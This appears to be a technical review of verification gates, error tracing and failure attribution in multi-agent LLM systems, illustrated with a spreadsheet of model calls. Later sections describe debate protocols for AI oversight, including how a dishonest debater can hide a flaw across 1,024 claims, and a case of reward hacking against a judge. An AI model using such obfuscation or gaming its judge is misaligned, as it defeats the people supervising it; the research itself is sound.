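Singh and Pawar conclude that when a check runs matters more than which method it uses. Their comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the gates passed corrections on and the check at the end could not. That check ran after the last agent had finished, so the report was the same with or without it, and the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must be chance variation between runs.

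A fairer comparison would be with a final check that deletes the false numbers it finds. In the first experiment, the number matcher still found 67% of them in the final version. If it found the same share of the 60.7% that survived without checks, about 20% would remain, close to the 16.2% with gates. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models. There is still a good reason to check early, because deleting a number at the end would leave behind any growth rate that the Analyst had calculated from it.

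The fall in detection may also be partly harmless. Without any checks, nearly 40% of the false numbers had dropped out by the final report, so a judge could not have found them there.

The gates seem to have used the same reference data as the number matcher in the first experiment. According to the paper, that matcher used the dataset's correct answers, the passages of the filings that support them, and the Researcher's output before it was falsified. Few users would have the answers or an unfalsified copy of the output, though they may have the filings. In the example workbook, the equivalent would be a column of correct amounts, and a company that had one would not need call A.

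The paper's model of survival is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that each gate misses false numbers independently. It multiplies the shares that the gates missed (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%) and predicts that 10.6% of false numbers survive. But the gates tended to miss the same numbers, so 23.1% escaped all three. The final survival rate was lower, at 16.2%, only because some false numbers disappeared without a gate catching them.

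The 89.3% is a share of all 346 false numbers, but only 24.6% of them were still in the Writer's text when the third gate checked it. The gate found 10.7% of the 346, or about 43% of those it could have found, so the 89.3% does not show that errors become almost impossible to catch once the Writer has used them. The first and second gates found 78% and 74% of the false numbers they could have found.

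Singh and Pawar also did not test the first gate alone. After it had flagged three quarters of the false numbers, 70.2% were still in the Analyst's text. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate had flagged many of them again, so the repetition may have helped. They tested only planted numbers in a straight line of agents, with mostly older models, and acknowledge that they did not try changes below 5%, which would be harder to catch. The study is good evidence that comparing numbers with reliable references before agents calculate with them removes many errors, but weak evidence about how much of the benefit comes from checking early.

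### Checks written for each step

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic checks in plans that branch and merge. In its system, VeriMAP, a strong model (GPT-4.1) divides a task into steps and writes a test for each one, either as a short program or as an instruction to a checking model. A cheaper model carries out the steps. If a step fails its test three times, the planner makes a new plan. The comparison system had the same planner, but its checking model received only each step's instructions and context, not a specific test.

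| Tasks | Accuracy: VeriMAP / rival | Wrong answers that passed | Right answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming | 40.5% / 28.4% | 23.0% / 71.6% | 21.6% / 0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 41.2% / 29.0% | 55.4% / 65.4% | 1.0% / 1.4% |
| Questions on several news articles | 78.2% / 77.6% | 21.2% / 18.8% | 4.8% / 14.2% |

The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, the rival's checking model accepted every wrong program, because 71.6% is exactly the share of programming tasks that the rival system got wrong. VeriMAP's tests were much stricter, but they also rejected about half of the correct programs. They helped most in programming, where the planner wrote an average of 14 small test programs per task. On the news questions, the planner relied mainly on written instructions to a model, and accuracy barely changed.

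Nearly all the wrong answers in olympiad mathematics still passed these tests. This is partly because the system retries until the tests pass, which leaves mostly errors that the tests cannot detect. A pass after several retries is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a pass on the first attempt.

One of the mathematics problems shows why a check may need information from an earlier step. The executing model proposed two solutions, one of them false. The rival system's checking model had access only to the step that produced them, and it approved both. VeriMAP's plan also passed the original equation to the later step, where a programmed test caught the false solution.

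### When a gate pays for itself

A gate is worth having if the errors it removes would cost more than the gate does. Let *p* be the chance that a value is wrong, *d* the gate's detection rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Let *W* be the harm that an undetected error does to everything that depends on the value, *c* the cost of running the gate once, and *h* the cost of having a person resolve a flag. The gate pays if

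*p* × *d* × *W* > *c* + (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) × *h*

The left side is the harm avoided, and the bracket on the right is the chance that the check raises a flag, correctly or not. *W* grows with the number of dependents, as in the query about battery fires, and shrinks if later steps would mask the error.

Suppose again that a clerk's check costs £1 and that removing a pound of error is worth 1p. A wrong label on a £200 claim then does £2 of harm. If *p* is 2% and the gate has gpt-oss-20b's rates, it avoids 2.2p of harm per row, but the clerk's work on flagged rows costs 3.1p. If the model call costs almost nothing, the gate is worth its cost for claims above about £275. With self-review's rates, the threshold rises to about £2,100, because the clerk would spend most of the time on false alarms. Without a gate, having the clerk read every row would be worth the cost only for claims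 above £5,000.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) adds that a check competes with other uses of the same budget. A better model or a higher reasoning setting for call B might halve its error rate. That would remove 10 of the 20 wrong labels and raise no flags, compared with 11 for the gate.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) injected faults into more than 100 workflow graphs and measured the damage to the final answer. Faults in the last node did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Nodes with many inputs were also vulnerable, but the number of nodes that used a node's output had almost no effect on the damage. Their system therefore gives priority to checking the last node, then the first, then those with the most inputs.

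The two results are compatible because each of these workflows produced one answer. An extra dependent inside such a workflow gives an error another path to the same answer, and later nodes can often correct it. In a database join, each extra dependent is another wrong record. *W* should therefore count the affected results, not the arrows leaving a node. Ro and colleagues' ranking also assumes that a fault already exists, so a user still has to multiply by the chance that the node makes one. For example, H1 has 2,000 inputs, but its formula makes no errors of its own once someone has checked it.

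### Gates in the example workbook

The check for wrong amounts and labels belongs before the sum. Catching a wrong label prevents the same harm wherever the company does it, so the best place for a gate depends on *d* and the costs. In column F, a reviewer can compare the label with the complaint beside it. After the sum, the only trace of the error is a total of £119,800 instead of £120,000, and *d* is practically zero. A gate after call C is no better, because a reviewer who sees only the total and the reserve will find them consistent.

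Call C can still make its own mistakes, but the formula `=AND(H2>=H1, H2<=1.5*H1)` is enough to catch a reserve with an extra zero, without using a model. A person still has to read the refund rules in J2 first, because a check that uses those rules as its standard can't find a mistake in them.

For the rows, it makes sense to run the tests that take the least compute first, as in the database cascade in *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Here, the counts and the search for each amount in its complaint don't need a model. A model from a different family than call B could then check the labels on claims above £275 against the complaint and the company's refund policy. If the company uses column F to decide whom to pay, it should review the small claims too.

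Finally, the gate has to be able to stop the calculation. Suppose column G holds "ok" for every row that has passed or that a clerk has resolved. H1 could then be

`=IF(COUNTIF(G2:G1001, "ok")<1000, "unresolved rows", SUMIF(F2:F1001, "valid", E2:E1001))`

Counting passes is safer than counting flags, because a failed review produces no flag and so looks like approval. In Tanveer's experiment, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and were counted as acceptances. The user also has to clear column G before refreshing columns E and F, or an old "ok" will stay beside a new label.

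## Tracing a wrong result back to its source

Suppose the company used the example workbook before anyone added gates. In spring, H1 showed £130,800. By autumn, the company has settled every claim and knows the correct total was £120,000. It wants to find the wrong cell so it can correct the figures that depended on it and prevent the same error next month.

### Following precedents backwards

The search starts at the wrong result and moves from each node to its precedents until it reaches the original error. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) applies this method to the logs of AI agents. It follows both data dependencies, where one step used another's output, and control dependencies, where one step decided whether another would run. H1 has something like both, because it uses an amount in column E only if column F contains "valid".

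In a long chain, each step backwards rules out a large part of the graph. But H1 has 2,000 direct precedents, so the graph alone hardly narrows the search, and the company needs subtotals to compare. If its bank records show the payments for each of 20 weeks, with 50 complaints a week, comparing each week's subtotal with those records reduces the search to 50 rows. A matching subtotal doesn't prove that a week is free of errors, because two errors can cancel.

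In the week that doesn't match, a clerk finds that the amount requested in complaint 600 is £1,200, while E601 contains 12,000. That looks like a mistake by call A, but it is one only if the figure in the complaint was already £1,200 when call A read it.

### What to record for each call

An ordinary formula needs no separate record. With the same inputs, H1 gives the same total in autumn as it did in spring. A cell with a model call holds only the current formula and the latest answer, so somebody has to save the rest when the call runs:

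- the full prompt, as the model received it after the program had filled in the cell contents
- the inputs, such as the text of the complaint
- the model version and its settings
- the answer, before anyone edits or refreshes it
- the time

Each item can change later without leaving a trace in the cell. Somebody may have edited the refund rules in J2, or the customer may have corrected her complaint. The time shows whether call C ran before the last batch of calls A and B and so used a half-updated total. If a vendor replaces models without notice, the user may be unable to find out the version, and the date is the best substitute.

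*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records help. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, using a small program that saved every request to the model and every reply. They then asked a model to name the step where each failure began. It was right in 30% of cases with the full record, 23% without the description of the system and its settings, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without either. The researchers also examined 184 failures in an older collection that contains only outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

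### Why running the call again proves little

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a correct answer today doesn't show that the call in spring was correct. Suppose call A misreads complaint 600 one time in five. A single rerun will be correct 80% of the time, and five reruns will all be correct 33% of the time. The clerk would need 14 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. If the vendor has replaced the model, even 14 may not be enough.

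Reruns are more useful for testing a suspicion. When Chen and colleagues let a program rerun the system from a suspected step to test the effect of a different input, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. In a spreadsheet, a cleaner test is to keep all the other saved answers and change only the suspected one. If the clerk types 1,200 into E601, H1 falls to £120,000, so this one cell accounts for the whole discrepancy. If H1 had fallen to £121,000 instead, at least one more error would remain.

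### Recalculating everything that depended on the error

After finding the source, the company follows the graph forwards to see what the correction affects. Correcting E601 affects only H1 and H2. Correcting an outdated rule in J2 affects all 1,000 labels in column F, any gate results that depend on them, H1, and H2. The company has to refresh these in that order. Comparing the new labels with the saved ones shows which rows changed, and a person can read those rows.

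The graph covers only the workbook, so it doesn't include a reserve that someone typed into the annual accounts, or the letters sent to customers whose claims call B had rejected. The recorded times help to find these effects, because they show which decisions the company took while the wrong value was in place.

### How often models find the faulty step

Agent developers would like a model to do this search for them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of how well models can do it. The test contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems, which three experts spent 84 hours labelling. An error is *decisive* if correcting it, and letting the run continue correctly from there, would turn the failure into a success. A model must name the exact step where the earliest decisive error occurred or, in an easier version,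 the agent that took that step.

GPT-4o found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. These are averages over two very different sets of logs, and guessing would already have done fairly well on one of them:

| | Short logs (up to 10 steps) | Long logs (up to 130 steps) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent, best method | 52.7% | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Right agent, guessing | 29.1% | 12.0% | 20.6% |
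| Right step, best method | 20.4% | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Right step, guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the faulty step showed the model the log one step at a time and asked whether there was a mistake yet. On short logs, it was right 25.5% of the time when the model knew the correct final answer and 15.3% of the time, worse than guessing, when it didn't. A company that knows the correct total therefore has an advantage. The methods were better at finding patterns than at explaining single failures. Across all the long logs, every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures.

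Newer methods do better, at least on short logs, where *SIRCA* (2026) finds the exact step in 44.4% of cases. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), five existing methods found 30% to 36% of the faulty steps in Who&When but only 3% to 13% in a new set of 1,140 longer logs. Comparing each suspicious step with the instructions it had received, to separate inherited errors from new ones, raised the best result on the longer logs to 24.1%.

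Many wrong guesses about the source of a fault are close to it. *DataTrace* (2026) tested agents that search for the cause of faults in data. When GPT-4o mini was wrong, 60% of its answers lay on the path between the cause and the symptom, and on average it stopped about one link too early. GPT-5 mini named no cause in 60% of cases but was right in 88% of the rest, which is probably more useful to someone who has to act on the answer. When data had drifted silently, with no failed test to start from, models of the GPT-5 family retrieved nearly all the evidence but often could not narrow it down to one cause. By comparison, REPA's 77% success in locating faults was measured on agents that returned an obvious notice of failure.

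### One label for several errors

Suppose call A reads a valid £1,200 claim as £12,000, and call B labels the same claim "not valid". H1 is then £1,200 too low. If the company finds and corrects only the label, H1 becomes £10,800 too high. Both cells need correcting, but a list that records one cause per failure would omit one of them.

Who&When is a list of failed runs with labeled errors. If a run has independent errors at steps 3 and 7, only step 3 is labeled. A tool that reports step 7 gets no credit, even though the run will still fail if a developer fixes only step 3. The labels also don't show which errors cause others. *AgentTrace* (2026), which traces causes through a graph, leaves failures with several simultaneous causes to future work.

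Even a single error can reasonably be blamed on more than one step. If call B mislabels a complaint and a gate passes it, Who&When's rule blames call B. Chen and colleagues would blame the gate, because the system could still have recovered until the gate passed the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible explanations, and finds that models do much better when the test accepts more than one.

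Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled 841 errors in 148 agent logs, or 5.7 per log. They then tested whether models could name both the type of each error and the step where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 11%. Inconsistent labels may explain some of the shortfall. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found a log in which the same fault, a badly written request to a tool, is labelled as the tool's error in two steps and as the model's error in the next two.

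*EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections between errors to find more of them. Its graph has a node for each *type* of error, and an arrow from type A to type B means A tends to lead to B. The researchers draw an arrow if A usually comes first and B is more common in logs that contain A. Suppose A comes first in 80% of the logs that contain both, and B occurs in 60% of the logs with A but only 20% of those without it. The arrow's weight is then √(0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2)), or about 0.57. They test some arrows by having a model repair error A, keeping all tool outputs as they were, and checking whether B disappears from the rest of the run. A detector first lists the errors it finds in a log, then uses the graph to look again for types that are likely to follow from them.

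With this help, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for naming error types in TRAIL's research tasks rose from 33.5% to 42.1%. Its joint accuracy for type and step rose only from 13.7% to 15.3% in those tasks, and from 1.4% to 2.0% in the software tasks. Most other models also got better at naming types, though Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse on the research tasks. Hou and colleagues built the graph from the same logs they tested it on, but two models still improved when the researchers used separate logs for building and testing.

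The additional errors that EDGE found were mostly planning errors, which tend to be consequences of earlier errors, so finding them does less to help trace a fault to its source. Detection of system errors, which tend to come first, barely changed in one of the three models examined and fell in the other two. Hou and colleagues also note that datasets with several labels per log are scarce and contain few examples of each error type.

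### A flaw that nobody can locate

All these methods assume that someone who looks at the faulty step will recognise the fault, and that there is time to look. Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which this fails in *Debate update* (2020). They were studying *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for different answers and break their arguments into smaller claims until a person can judge a single claim.

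Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a statement F that both debaters know is false. The debater picks a related statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one claim is wrong, but neither debater knows which.

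The dishonest debater then splits each claim in the same way. After two rounds there are four claims, and each is equally likely to be the one that is wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is wrong. In this situation, known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, the honest debater can say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 claims at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 973 for a 95% chance.

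The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument can also depend on 1,024 steps all being right. A dishonest opponent can claim that the honest argument contains a mistake without saying where. Checking steps gives the judge little help, since almost every step in a dishonest argument is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they don't say how often the arguments fooled judges. They conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the conclusion wrong. The example workbook is small enough, since a clerk can read all 1,000 rows.

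### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits a claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part further. The prover earns points if the estimate was wrong in that direction and loses points if it was wrong in the other. In the last round, a human decides what is true.

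Suppose the prover splits a false claim into four parts, five times in a row, which again gives 1,024 small claims with one flaw in an unknown place. The estimator gives each one a 1/1,024 chance of being false. If the prover picks a claim and bets that it is true, the prover wins 1/1,024 of a point when the claim is true and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point when it is the flawed one. The prover gains nothing on average, so the estimator can defeat the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

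The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists and needs only limited computation beyond the prover's. That extra computation grows roughly as 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. The factor is 64 for two parts, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few parts. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

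An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the whole has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some small *ρ*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4.

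In a dependency graph, this means no node on the debate's path may depend heavily on a few of its inputs. Suppose every claim in the example workbook is for £200 and only the labels can be wrong. The statement "H1 is exactly right" is false if any one of the 1,000 labels is wrong, so *ρ* is 1,000. The statement "H1 is less than 10% off" is false only if at least 60 labels are wrong, so *ρ* is about 17. A mathematical proof in which every step is necessary is like the first statement.

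If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it along with the dishonest ones. This is safe but solves only part of the original problem, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and their own protocol for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

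The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. It does this by redefining stability. The new definition limits the overall probability that each part is wrong, whereas the old one used the probability given the other parts.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models with this protocol, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters and questions about long texts. Training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, the provers' rewards stayed near or below zero, and the parts often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou say this does not refute the theory, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiments can't rule out scale, because all the models were small and the debates shallow. They also didn't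 test arguments with hidden flaws, which the protocol is meant to handle.

Training with other forms of debate has gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained alone on a judge's scores kept scoring higher, but its accuracy in mathematics rose and then fell. Training two models to argue against each other reduced this problem.

### Call A, call B or the prompt

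In the example workbook, a person can look at a wrong row and its saved record and usually tell what went wrong:

| What the record shows | Where the error began |
|---|---|
| The complaint said £1,200, the prompt asked for the sum claimed, and the answer was 12,000 | call A |
| The prompt contained the 30-day rule, the purchase was 60 days old, and the answer was "valid" | call B |
| The prompt did not mention the 30-day rule, and the answer was "valid" for the same purchase | the prompt for call B |
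| The prompt contained an old version of the refund rules | J2 |
| The saved complaint differs from the current one, and the answer fits the saved one | a cell that nobody refreshed |
| The saved answer was right, but the cell contains something else | a later edit or a shifted row |

The company can separate the second case from the third by giving a careful clerk only the saved prompt and complaint. If the clerk also answers "valid", call B worked correctly and the prompt needs repair. Without the saved prompt, the company can't tell whether call B failed to apply the rule or never received it.

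A single row can still mislead, because a prompt that omits the rule and a misreading by call B can produce the same wrong label. The company should look at all the wrong rows together. If nearly all of them concern purchases older than 30 days, the prompt or J2 is the likely source. If the errors are spread across all kinds of complaints, call B itself is probably the source. If those errors begin on one date, the company should check whether the model version changed that day.
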